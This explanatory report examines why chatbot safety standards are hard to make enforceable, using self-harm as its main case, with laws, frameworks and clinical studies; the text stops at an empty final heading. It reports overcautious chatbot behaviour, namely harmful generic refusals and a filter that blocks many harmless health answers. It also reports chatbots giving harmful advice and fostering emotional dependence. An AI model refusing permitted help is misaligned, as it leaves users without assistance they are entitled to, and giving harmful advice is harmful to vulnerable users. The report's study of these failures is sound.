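# Why safety standards for chatbots are hard to implement

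## What is a chatbot safety standard, and what does it need before it can be enforced?

A chatbot is a program that holds open-ended conversations by generating text or speech with a language model. Well-known general-purpose examples are ChatGPT (OpenAI), Gemini (Google), Claude (Anthropic) and Grok (xAI). Companion chatbots are a narrower group that people use for company, and they can keep up something like a relationship over many conversations. A chatbot safety standard, in the loosest sense, is an agreed statement of what a chatbot must do or avoid so that it does not hurt the people who talk to it.

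People agreed early on the broad principles of chatbot safety. Hardly anyone defends a chatbot that encourages self-harm or deceives a child. But engineers cannot build a safe chatbot, and inspectors cannot check whether it is safe, until someone defines "safe" more precisely. This is unusually hard to do for chatbots, partly because of how they work.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A developer begins with a language model, a program that learns from an enormous quantity of text to predict the next word or word fragment. At that stage it continues a cruel text as fluently as a kind one. The developer then trains it further on examples of preferred answers. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and training shifts the model towards the ones they favoured. OpenAI intended the first draft of its *Large Language Model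 Spec* (2024), which describes how its models should behave, as a guide for the researchers and labellers who prepare such data.

The operator, the company that offers the chatbot to the public, adds standing instructions that users normally do not see. It may also install filters that scan the user's messages and the model's replies. The operator may not be the company that trained the model, so two products built on the same model can have quite different protections.

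Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, measured how much these layers matter. They asked five chatbots 30 questions about suicide and collected 30,000 replies. They asked each question 100 times through the chatbot's public website and 100 times through its API, the connection that outside developers use to build apps. On the six questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous to answer, the models gave a direct answer 24.8% of the time through the API and 4.6% of the time on the websites. Claude answered one question about firearm injuries in all 100 API runs and in none of the website runs. Gemini, however, was slightly more direct on its website overall. A teenager who types the same words into a video game built on one of these models may get the API's answers, unless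 the game's developer has added protections.

The same question can also get different replies. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and the program usually picks among them with some randomness. In one message in the study, the writer asked whether suicide might ever be justified and said they had exhausted all options. ChatGPT's website gave a direct answer in 34 runs out of 100, and Gemini's in 52. A direct answer was any reply that took up the question, so it could be a good one. Because the replies varied this much, an inspector who sent the message only once would have learned very little about either product.

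### From a norm to something enforceable

Some products that contain AI are easy to regulate. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, give the example of a car's AI-assisted braking system, which can reasonably face the same test as any other braking system. Regulators of brakes can rely on five things:

1. A norm, which is a statement of how the product ought to behave. A car should stop in time.
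2. A measurable requirement, which turns the norm into something an observer can count or time, such as a stopping distance from a given speed.
3. A safeguard that carries out the requirement. In a car this is the brake itself.
4. A test with a pass mark, so that two people who test the same product reach the same verdict.
5. Someone entitled to check, with access to the product and the power to act on a failure.

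Take "a chatbot must not encourage self-harm" through the same five steps and the gaps appear quickly.

The norm appears in company policy and in the law of at least one large state. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists preventing serious harm to users among the company's goals, and OpenAI's principles for teenagers add that the chatbot should urge a user at imminent risk to contact emergency services or crisis resources. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), or SB 243, forbids operators from offering a companion chatbot without a protocol to stop it from producing "suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm content".

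SB 243, as enacted in October 2025, sets a requirement that is only partly measurable. The protocol must include a notice that refers the user to a crisis service, such as a hotline, if the user expresses suicidal thoughts. An observer can see whether the notice appeared, but it is harder to determine whether the user "expressed" such thoughts. The legislators told operators to measure suicidal ideation by "evidence-based methods" without naming any. They also did not define self-harm content, so a table of national suicide statistics might or might not count.

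Clinicians have shown that a standard can be more exact. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a validation study of an open-source test called VERA-MH, three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations on five dimensions, including whether the chatbot detects a possible risk, confirms it and guides the user to human care. Only 1.5% of the detection ratings recorded a potentially harmful failure to flag a risk, but 53.3% of the confirmation ratings recorded high potential for harm because the chatbot had never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was unsafe at that moment. Engineers can implement a requirement to ask whether the user is safe now, and inspectors can count how often a chatbot meets it. SB 243 has no such requirement, and a chatbot that shows a hotline number without asking anything would seem to satisfy the law's notice provision.

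Companies also have safeguards, such as model training, message filters and crisis notices. The Californian "protocol" lets operators choose which to use. These safeguards vary in quality. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (2026) found that chatbots matched clinical benchmarks adequately when the risk was very low or very high but failed in between, where the most judgment is needed. Several of the models reviewed are now old, and current ones may do better. But products still do not fully follow written rules. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI calls its rules "an interface, not an implementation" and concedes that its models do not yet fully follow them, in part because no training process can cover every situation.

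For the fourth step, tests exist, but the law sets no pass mark. Cantor and colleagues in effect ran such a test, and their results show why a score has to be interpreted before it can become a threshold. A score of zero direct answers can be reassuring or worrying, depending on the question. Grok's website gave no direct answers to five of the six most dangerous questions, but it also gave none, in 100 runs, to a user who wrote that they were having suicidal thoughts and asked for advice. The researchers warn that a refusal can do harm. When the websites did directly answer questions from the two riskiest groups, 73.9% of the replies included a crisis referral. SB 243 does not make clear whether 73.9% would be good enough, or whether all of those questions would count as a user "expressing" suicidal thoughts.

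California's SB 243 is weakest at the last step, checking compliance. From July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many referral notices they issued and what protocols they have. The office must publish the data, but the data will not show how many users should have received a notice and did not, and the law gives the office no power to test a chatbot. Legislators had considered third-party audits, but amendments replaced them with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support after this and other changes, according to a September 2025 floor analysis for the California Legislature. Enforcement is therefore left to the courts, where anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. A judge can check compliance only after somebody has been hurt, and has no pass mark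 to apply.

### Two meanings of "standard"

Confusingly, lawyers also use "standard" for a legal command whose content a judge must fill in after people have acted. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, contrasts this with a rule, whose content lawmakers set before people act. SB 243 contains both. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, a rule requires the chatbot, by default, to remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. A standard requires the operator to take "reasonable measures" to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for that user.

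Kaplow argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to apply, because people have to work out what they mean before acting and an adjudicator has to work it out again later. On this view, a legislature that writes "reasonable measures" passes the cost of settling the details to operators and courts. That can be sensible when legislators know less than the companies do, but it gives little help to an engineer who has to ship a product this month.

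Engineers use the word "standard" to mean nearly the opposite. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines it as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Such a document is meant to settle details in advance. A lawyer could therefore complain that a statute gives chatbots nothing but standards, while an engineer complains that the same statute gives them none. To avoid this confusion, this report calls the engineers' document a technical standard and the lawyers' open-ended command a reasonable-measures duty.

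### Design, outcome or process

A requirement can also apply at different points in a company's work. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish rules about the technology or steps a firm must use, the results it must achieve, and how it must plan and manage. For chatbots, these are requirements on design, outcomes and process.

A design requirement might oblige the chatbot to show a crisis hotline whenever a user asks for instructions for self-harm. Anyone can check whether it does. The main weakness of such a requirement is that it prescribes one response, which may be too much for some cases and too little for others. A user in despair who never asks for instructions would not be shown the hotline. A chatbot can also meet the requirement and still fail the user. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (2026), another review, describes research on 29 chatbots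 in which most offered emergency resources but often could not give accurate information about them.

An outcome requirement would limit bad results, such as by setting a maximum number of replies that encourage self-harm per thousand test conversations, and let the company decide how to meet that limit. This is closest to what the public wants. It works only if the regulator can measure the outcome, which Coglianese and Lazer note is often difficult or prohibitively expensive. *Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) adds that firms may game the target.

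A process requirement makes a company identify the ways its chatbot could contribute to self-harm, write a plan, test and monitor the chatbot, and correct problems. The Californian protocol is mostly of this kind. The danger is that companies will complete the paperwork without making their chatbots safer. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that made firms plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not make them follow the plans, and that kept the plans from the public. Process rules can still work. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with such planning laws, and less foodborne illness after food companies had to plan for hazards.

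Coglianese and Lazer argue that design rules suit industries whose firms and technology are similar and stable, outcome rules suit harms that a government can measure cheaply, and process rules suit cases where neither condition holds. Coglianese and Crum put AI in the last group because its uses are so varied and change so fast. They make an exception for well-specified risks, and their example is a chatbot that receives a request for self-harm instructions. Self-harm is therefore one of the easier cases, but there is still no set threshold that a chatbot must meet to pass.

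The argument that outcomes are too hard to measure has also weakened somewhat. Cantor and colleagues sorted their 30,000 replies with an automated classifier that agreed with human coders on 96.3% of a sample. This let them easily measure whether a reply to a single message was direct, but they did not measure how harmful it was or what happens over a long conversation.

Most proposals mix the types, but people disagree about who should write the detailed part. Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) argue in *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* that legislation should generally set the direction and leave specific problems to voluntary industry standards, which are easier to update. Most of them work at Google, which would gain influence from this arrangement. Schiff sees this delegation as shifting responsibility from legislators, who answer to the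 public, to technical bodies that are relatively opaque and sometimes captured by the industry.

Only a few of those bodies operate at the top level. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write global standards for information technology through a joint committee. Under ISO/IEC (1994), a standard needed approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that voted before it could be published. Two committees, CEN and CENELEC, write standards for Europe and have become more influential because the European Union decided to regulate AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, publishes a risk management framework for AI that focuses on process. Schiff points out that what these bodies publish is voluntary until a law refers to it.

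## What rules and standards applied to chatbots in 2023?

In 2023, people often said that AI had almost no rules. BigDATAwire's *Self-Regulation Is the Standard in AI, for Now* (2023) reported that in April the US Congress was not close to passing any new AI law. The article quoted Andrew Burt, the founder of an AI law firm: "Nobody knows how to manage risk. Everybody does it differently."

In 2023, companies already had to obey data-protection and consumer law, China's binding regulation on generative AI took effect in August, and there was plenty of voluntary guidance. But it is hard to find a rule from that year that was both binding and specific about what a chatbot should tell a person in trouble. The specific binding rules mostly dealt with other matters, such as checking a user's age.

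### Older laws that still applied

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first, ordering OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data. It saw no legal basis for collecting personal data to train the model, and it objected that ChatGPT did not check ages and so exposed children to unsuitable replies, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Italian watchdog's temporary block on ChatGPT*. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy and agreeing to cooperate.

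Less than two weeks later the regulator, Garante privacy, set its terms, which it summarised in the press release *ChatGPT* (2023). OpenAI had to ask new users in Italy to declare that they were over 18, and had to put existing users through an age gate. By 30 September it also had to install an age verification system to keep out children under 13 and teenagers whose parents had not consented.

An engineer can start work from an order like that, though it has gaps. The age gate relied on whatever age the user typed in. The announcement gave no method or acceptable error rate for the verification system, and no guidance on how ChatGPT should answer a child who got past the check.

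The Garante later based its complaint about age checks on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which require companies to take "appropriate" measures. This is a duty to take reasonable measures, and the regulator itself had specified what they should be. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for failing to set up age verification, but in March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision. The judge held that the case belonged to the Irish regulator, which had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base nine months before the fine. The judge did not examine the alleged breaches, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Three years after the original order, the case had therefore not settled whether OpenAI's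 age checks were good enough.

American consumer law also applied. In a blog post, an attorney at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, warned companies that FTC cases commonly involve design tricks that lead people into harmful choices. *Chatbots Are Not People* (Claypool, 2023), a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, quotes the warning, which doesn't specify when friendly persuasion becomes a trick.

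California already had a more exact rule, which since 2019 had required bots used in commercial transactions and political campaigns to disclose that they were bots. The rule was binding, and disclosure is easy to build and check. Claypool considered the rule too weak, because people can become emotionally entangled with a chatbot even when they know it is a bot.

### The voluntary documents

The most detailed American guidance was NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which appeared in January. Nobody had to follow it, and it covers every use of AI, so it has no section on chatbots. It divides the work into four functions called govern, map, measure and manage. A company worried about self-harm would go through them roughly like this:

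1. Govern: assign responsibility and write policies.
2. Map: work out who will use the chatbot and what could go wrong, and decide how much risk to accept.
3. Measure: choose metrics, test the chatbot in conditions similar to real use, and keep monitoring it after launch.
4. Manage: rank the risks, respond to them, and have a way to switch the system off.

One item under "measure" comes close to a pass mark. The company should demonstrate that the system is safe and that the remaining risk "does not exceed the risk tolerance". But the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance", and where no guidelines exist, it leaves organisations to define a reasonable level themselves. One operator could accept a harmful reply in one of every thousand risky conversations and another in only one of every million, and both could be following the framework.

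NIST left this open partly because the acceptable level of risk depends on the use, and a figure that suits a shopping assistant would not suit a crisis line. NIST also acknowledged that experts had not agreed on robust ways to measure AI risk, so it had no settled test on which to base a number. It expected others to write "profiles" adapting the framework to particular uses, such as hiring and fair housing. NIST is now revising the framework, according to a notice on the web version of one chapter, NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023).

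In July the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the eight commitments, which include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), publishing reports on models' limits, and rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses.

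These promises did little for people using chatbots that summer. Commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than those already released, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the red-teaming promise did not apply to ChatGPT as it then was. The priorities for red-teaming were weapons, hacking, the control of physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias. They did not include self-harm, although the danger was already publicly known. Earlier that year, Claypool recounts, a Belgian father of two had killed himself after weeks of conversation with a chatbot on the platform Chai. The commitments mentioned children only in a general promise to protect them.

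The text described the testing of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry". The companies also promised to set up or join a forum to develop and adopt shared standards, and the text gave NIST's framework as an example of such a standard. That framework lets each company decide how much risk to tolerate.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, had the same limitation. It is a voluntary standard for an organisation's AI management system, which covers its policies, responsibilities and procedures for reviewing risk. A company can meet the standard without setting any particular limit on what its chatbot says.

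### What governments were writing

China went furthest in regulating chatbots in 2023. The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) were the country's first binding regulation on generative AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. They took effect on 15 August and covered services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers had to cooperate with inspections and explain their training data and algorithms on request. Services that could sway public opinion needed a security assessment. For serious violations, officials could order a provider to suspend the service. These powers to check a chatbot are much stronger than those California gave its Office of Suicide Prevention two years later.

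The duties were vague. Providers had to take "effective measures" to keep minors from becoming over-reliant on the service or addicted to it, and they could not endanger anyone's psychological well-being. The rules did not define over-reliance or limit hours of use. One article required providers to give people who labelled training data by hand "clear, specific, and feasible tagging rules". In effect, the government required each company to write the missing specification itself. Chinese regulators later added numerical standards.

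The US government's largest effort was the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which President Biden signed on 30 October. It applied mainly to government rather than to private companies, so most of its influence on chatbots would have had to come through agencies' later work. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025, according to a note in *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*.

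The EU's AI Act was still unfinished in 2023. In *Appropriateness is all you need!*, Kempt, Lavie and Nagel (2023) criticised that spring's draft. The draft placed general-purpose chatbots in a "limited" risk class, where the main duty was transparency, while a chatbot built for education would count as high-risk. They objected that a company could fully disclose how it built a chatbot without making the replies any less harmful. They also thought the limited-risk class was wrong for general-purpose chatbots, because these are intended for conversation about nearly everything.

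### Principles without methods

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) counted 84 sets of principles or guidelines. It found growing agreement on a few ideas, such as transparency, fairness and avoiding harm, but large differences over what these meant and how to put them into practice.

Mittelstadt, in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), explained why agreement of this kind guarantees little. Doctors also rely on broad principles, but they share the aim of helping the patient and have a long professional tradition, proven ways to put principles into practice, and legal accountability when they fail. AI developers had far less of all this. Morley and colleagues argued in their review, *From What to How*, that the field had spent its effort on what AI ethics should be and too little on how to carry it out.

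The World Economic Forum's *Chatbots RESET* (2020) was an early attempt to explain how to put principles for healthcare chatbots into practice. It lists 75 actions under ten principles and divides them between developers, healthcare providers and regulators. For example, under the principle that chatbots should cause no avoidable harm, developers should design a robust hand-off for when the AI fails. Those who deploy the chatbot should record its mistakes, share them with developers and regulators, and train staff to know when to intervene. Each action is optional, suggested or required, depending on which of four risk types the chatbot falls into.

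This is much more useful than a bare principle because a project manager could turn it into a task list, although somebody would still have to decide what counts as a failure and how quickly a human must take over. The Forum's contributors noticed that a test was missing too, and one of their actions is to create a common testing framework and a standard dataset that would set a "minimum bar" for a chatbot's behaviour. They scheduled this for the last stage, when chatbots would already be spreading through society. None of the actions were binding, including those labelled "required".

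### Which rule would have caught Tessa?

A chatbot failure from 2023 offers a practical test of these documents. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, reportedly fired its helpline workers after they unionised and replaced them with a chatbot, Tessa. Claypool recounts that Tessa gave harmful advice and soon went offline. The test assumes that all of the documents already existed, although some came out only later that year.

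| Document | Whom it bound | What it would have done about Tessa |
|---|---|---|
| California's bot disclosure law | Users of bots in commerce and political campaigns | Probably nothing, and disclosure does not improve advice |
| NIST framework | Nobody | Prompted realistic tests and monitoring, if the charity chose to use it |
| White House commitments | Nobody by law; 15 companies made promises | Nothing, since the charity had not signed |
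| China's interim measures | Providers serving the public in mainland China | Forbidden the harm, but only in China |
| US executive order | Mainly federal agencies | Nothing directly |
| Draft EU AI Act | Nobody yet | Nothing in the United States |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Nobody | Called for a risk review, if the charity adopted it |
| World Economic Forum framework | Nobody | Called for tests of the dialogue and a hand-off to humans |

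The documents that would have helped most were voluntary. The World Economic Forum's document also had a loophole, because a chatbot's risk type depended partly on its intended purpose, and a helpline could plausibly describe its purpose as either treating a condition or giving information about it. A chatbot that treated a serious condition fell into the second-highest risk type, while one that only gave information about the same condition fell into the lowest, where many actions could be optional.

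Testing would also have required someone who knew which answers could harm users. A tip about cutting calories is harmless to most people but dangerous to someone with anorexia, so a general filter for toxic language would miss it. But an eating disorder charity is better placed than almost anyone to write a test for such advice. In Tessa's case, the lack of any obligation to test probably mattered more than the lack of technical detail. Companies that make general-purpose chatbots have a harder job because they would need this knowledge for every vulnerable group.

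### What critics asked for

Some critics at the time did propose more exact rules. Giansiracusa, in Scientific American's *Three Easy Ways to Make AI Chatbots Safer*, saw more agreement on the need to regulate AI than on what the regulation should contain. He noted that Mira Murati, who led the team behind ChatGPT, wanted governments involved but did not suggest how. His own proposal was to make companies do three things:

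- publish the text on which they first trained a chatbot;
- publish the guidelines they gave to the people who scored its answers;
- put a hidden statistical watermark in its output and register it with a federal agency.

An inspector could check all of these. OpenAI later voluntarily did something close to the second when it published its model spec. But Giansiracusa compared the disclosures to a list of ingredients, which helps only people who know what the ingredients do. A parent could read the name of every website in the training data and still not know how the chatbot would answer a suicidal teenager.

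Claypool wanted to restrict chatbots directly. Some of his ten policies could be built quickly, such as limiting emojis and first-person pronouns and repeatedly reminding users that they are talking to an AI. These would make a chatbot seem less human, but its advice could be just as bad. He also proposed either treating every health-related AI tool by default as a medical device that needs approval from the US Food and Drug Administration before sale, or creating a stricter approval system. Of all the ideas circulating that year, this one had the best chance of stopping Tessa before launch. For companion chatbots, Claypool called for "rigorous safety testing to meet strict safety standards" before release, but nobody had written those standards yet.

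## Why does agreement on a norm not settle what the chatbot should say?

To write a strict safety standard for chatbots, someone must first decide what the agreed norm means in a particular conversation. Two people who agree that a chatbot must not encourage self-harm can read the same message from a user and want different replies. They would still disagree even if engineers could control exactly what a chatbot says.

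### Clear cases and doubtful cases

The legal philosopher Hart (1961), in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, discusses a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is plainly a vehicle, but it is less clear whether a bicycle or roller skates count, because they share only some features with a car. Hart used the term "open texture" for the way a general word can be clear in most cases and still leave doubt in others. Definitions reduce the doubt but cannot remove it, because they also consist of general words.

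Hart thought that lawmakers could not solve this problem by writing longer rules. They cannot foresee every combination of circumstances, so they have not decided what they want in the cases they failed to imagine. The people who banned vehicles from the park preferred quiet to cars, but they never considered whether quiet mattered more than a child's enjoyment of an electric toy car. An official who later rules on the toy car has to make that choice for the first time.

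Similarly, people who agree that a chatbot must not encourage self-harm are probably picturing one that urges a depressed user to die, rather than a nurse with a question about overdoses.

Lon Fuller, who debated Hart in 1958, objected that even the clear cases depend on what a rule is for. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts his example of patriots who want to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but a ban on vehicles in the park hardly seems aimed at it. Similarly, advice on cleaning a self-inflicted wound is "self-harm content" in ordinary speech, but a chatbot that withheld it would probably make the user less safe. Considering the norm's purpose helps here because nearly everyone agrees on what that purpose is. It helps less when one person thinks the norm exists to stop the chatbot from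 doing damage and another thinks it exists to get the user to a doctor.

### Five messages

The table applies the self-harm norm to five messages. A sensible person could defend either reply to each of them.

| Message | One defensible reply | Another defensible reply |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for an effective way to kill themselves | Decline, give a crisis number and leave it there | Decline, ask whether the user is safe right now, and keep talking |
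| A novelist wants a realistic scene in which a character overdoses | Write the scene without naming a drug or an amount | Ask how the writer is feeling before writing anything |
| A nurse asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous | Give the figure, as a reference book would | Withhold the figure and suggest a poison centre |
| A user writes "I am tired of everything" | Ask what has been going on | Ask directly about thoughts of suicide |
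| A user who was given a hotline number returns and refuses to call | Urge them again to contact the hotline or a person they trust | Stop mentioning the hotline for now and ask what puts them off |

The request for a method is the closest of the five to Hart's car. Both replies withhold the method, and few people would object. But the norm only settles what the chatbot must leave out, not whether it should drop the subject or start asking questions.

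The novelist's request is difficult because the chatbot sees only text. Most people who ask for such a scene are presumably writing fiction and would find repeated questions about their mental health tiresome, but a few may be describing their own plans through a character.

The nurse has said why she is asking, but anyone can claim to be a nurse. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026) worked with two trainee clinical psychologists to write rules for checking a chatbot's replies. The rules treat any question about medication quantities as a crisis signal and require the reply to include a crisis resource, such as the American suicide hotline number, 988. The nurse would therefore get a crisis resource every time she checked a quantity. Another rule forbids the chatbot from giving "a dose" of a medication it names. Whether a toxic threshold counts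 as a dose is the kind of question Hart had in mind.

"I am tired of everything" may be a complaint about work or a sign of suicidal thinking. OpenAI has acknowledged that signs of risk can be subtle, spread across several messages, or hidden in ordinary conversations. A chatbot could ask everybody about suicide, but serious cases are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.05% of messages, or five in every 10,000, contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Suppose a detector caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. Out of 10,000 messages, it would flag four or five correctly and about 100 wrongly. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an unnecessary question does, which people also disagree about.

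Telling a chatbot to be safe does not solve the problem either. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations between 18 chatbots and a program that played a teenager. In some, the chatbot's instructions gave the user's age and told it to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. With these instructions, failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, but failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. One plausible reason is that the instructions named emotional dependence but did not explain what an indirect sign of suicide risk looks like.

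A user who comes back after being given a hotline number has already had the standard response. Repeating it may drive them away, but dropping it may leave the chatbot as their only confidant. The second risk appeared in SAFE-Teen, where failures involving emotional dependence rose for more than 90% of the chatbots when the simulated teenager turned down outside help.

### When norms conflict

People who agree on a norm can still disagree about what a word in it covers. A chatbot also has to follow several norms at once, and people who accept all of them can rank them differently.

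Safety can conflict with privacy. A company might want to alert the parents of a teenager who mentions suicide, which could sometimes save a life. But Mock and colleagues note that adolescents often fear their parents will find out if they tell a healthcare provider about a problem. If teenagers expect the same from a chatbot, some will say nothing, and the alert will protect fewer of them. An alert could also make things worse for a teenager whose parents are the source of the danger.

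Honesty can also conflict with encouraging a user to call a crisis line. Suppose the user asks whether the line might send the police to their home. If it might, saying so could put them off calling, but a vague answer would deceive someone who is deciding whom to trust.

Respect for autonomy is a reason to let an adult refuse a referral, but a person in a crisis may refuse help they would later be glad of. A strict rule that chatbots must leave mental health to professionals would most harm people who cannot afford a professional or do not live near one.

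A refusal can harm the user, so it is not automatically the safe choice when norms conflict. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) points out that a user may experience a generic disclaimer as invalidating, and that in a crisis a refusal may fail to connect the person with help. The literature review in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (Zhu, Coifman and Jin, 2026) also notes distress caused by abrupt refusals. It is unclear how often refusals cause such harm, but a standard that counts every refusal as a success would not detect it.

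### Experts disagree too

Asking clinicians does not fully settle what a chatbot should say, because they sometimes disagree about which replies are desirable. In 2025, more than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI write model answers, rate replies and review its approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed over 1,800 replies to serious mental health situations, and OpenAI reported that they agreed 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. That is lower than it sounds, because two people tossing coins would agree about half the time.

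In the same report, OpenAI said that its new model complied with the company's desired behaviours in 91% of a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI defined those behaviours in its own guidelines, so a clinician who disagreed with the guidelines could accept the figure and still think many of the replies were wrong.

Some of the disagreements are large. In the validation study of the VERA-MH test, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, the clinicians' ratings differed 229 times. In the most common kind of disagreement (27.5% of those cases), one clinician rated the chatbot's behaviour as best practice and another saw high potential for harm.

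Jafari and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, such as empathy and correctness, using a five-point scale. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the scales and discussing practice ratings, then rated the replies separately without knowing which model had written each one. The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from real differences between the replies. Agreement on the eight qualities ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and by convention anything under 0.40 is poor.

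These figures may exaggerate the problem somewhat. If most replies are of similar quality, even small disagreements will lower the correlation. The psychiatrists' scores deviated by only about half a point on average. But they had a real disagreement about whether the chatbot was clear enough about its limits. One psychiatrist gave 92% of the replies a 2 on this quality, including 96% of those that another psychiatrist gave a 4.

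In interviews afterwards, the strict psychiatrist said that to score high, the chatbot had to state explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and did not claim to offer therapy. In general, the lenient psychiatrist asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, the strict one emphasised the user's culture and circumstances, and the third worried about replies "so cold or generic that the person closes the chat". More training with the rating scale would probably not remove these differences. Averaging the scores would not help much either, since a 2 and a 4 average to a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's view.

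The three psychiatrists in this study disagreed most about the high-severity cases, particularly those involving severe depression. Suicide was among the most divisive subjects, just behind hallucinations, while ADHD was the least divisive. Three people are too few to represent a profession, but the result makes sense because clinicians can agree that a person is in danger and still disagree about what to say to them.

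### Settling the question in writing

Someone can still settle a disagreement by simply deciding, as happened in a study by Lyu and colleagues. Two clinicians labelled 94 messages. In a trial on the first 19, they agreed least often on when a reply needed a crisis resource. One message showed that it was unclear whether "harm to self" included people who injure themselves without wanting to die. One of the clinicians decided in writing that this kind of self-injury would count and that disordered eating would not.

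As with Hart's toy car, the original wording left a choice open, and the clinician made it. An engineer can now build a chatbot that follows that choice, but another clinician might have chosen differently. The two clinicians disagreed about some aspect of 52 of the 94 messages, and for those the researchers used the more experienced clinician's labels.

The revised rules also narrowed what counted as acute distress, among other changes. Afterwards, the system correctly left alone 60.5% of the messages that, according to the clinicians, needed no crisis resource, up from 27.6%. But it caught only 83.3% of the messages that did need one, down from 94.4%. A safety norm doesn't specify how many false alarms to accept in order to avoid one missed crisis.

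Some effects of the revision were unintended. The researchers tested the system on 500 health questions that most of a panel of automated filters had judged harmless. After the revision, it blocked 16% of the replies, up from 6%. Most of the increase came from new wording in the instructions to the language model that read the messages, and only a little came from the clinicians' decisions.

The system also treated uncertain facts as if the worst case were true. Under that policy, only 56 of the 500 replies reached the user unchanged, and most of the others got an extra line recommending professional help. If the system had ignored uncertain facts instead, it would have blocked 24 replies rather than 80. The clinicians saw the drawbacks of the cautious policy and decided to keep it. The policy was a value judgment, and the most consequential one in the system.

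### Is code law?

According to a well-known argument, software can enforce a rule more completely than any law can. Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, wrote that every age has its own potential regulator and threat to liberty. On the internet, he argued, it is code, the software and hardware that determine what people can do there, including how easily they can protect their privacy. *The Laws of Cyberspace* gives the example of a site that requires a password. Most visitors cannot choose to ignore the password requirement the way they could ignore a sign.

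The programmer of a login gate decides in advance what counts as permission to enter, and the gate applies that decision to everybody. The decision may be bad, but it is unambiguous. If chatbots worked this way, a company could settle the meaning of "encourage self-harm" once and build that definition into its product.

A language model is different because no line of its code contains the rule. Training only makes some replies more likely than others. When Cantor and colleagues asked ChatGPT's website a question about justifying suicide, it answered directly about a third of the time, but no programmer chose that rate.

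Companies can surround the model with code that enforces fixed rules. Lyu and colleagues' system applies its rules the same way every time, once it has 16 facts about a conversation. An exact text search determines one of them, whether the reply contains 988 or 911, and would miss a correct British helpline number. The other 15, such as whether the user is in acute distress, come from a language model's reading of the conversation. The code therefore still relies on a language model to interpret the conversation, which is the hard part.

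Lessig's argument still applies to the company's overall power. The company decides which model, instructions and filters its users get, and users cannot vote on any of them. But Lessig was worried about code that controls people too effectively. Chatbots also present the opposite problem, because a company may choose a sensible rule and find that its product follows it only some of the time.

### Are a few shared norms enough?

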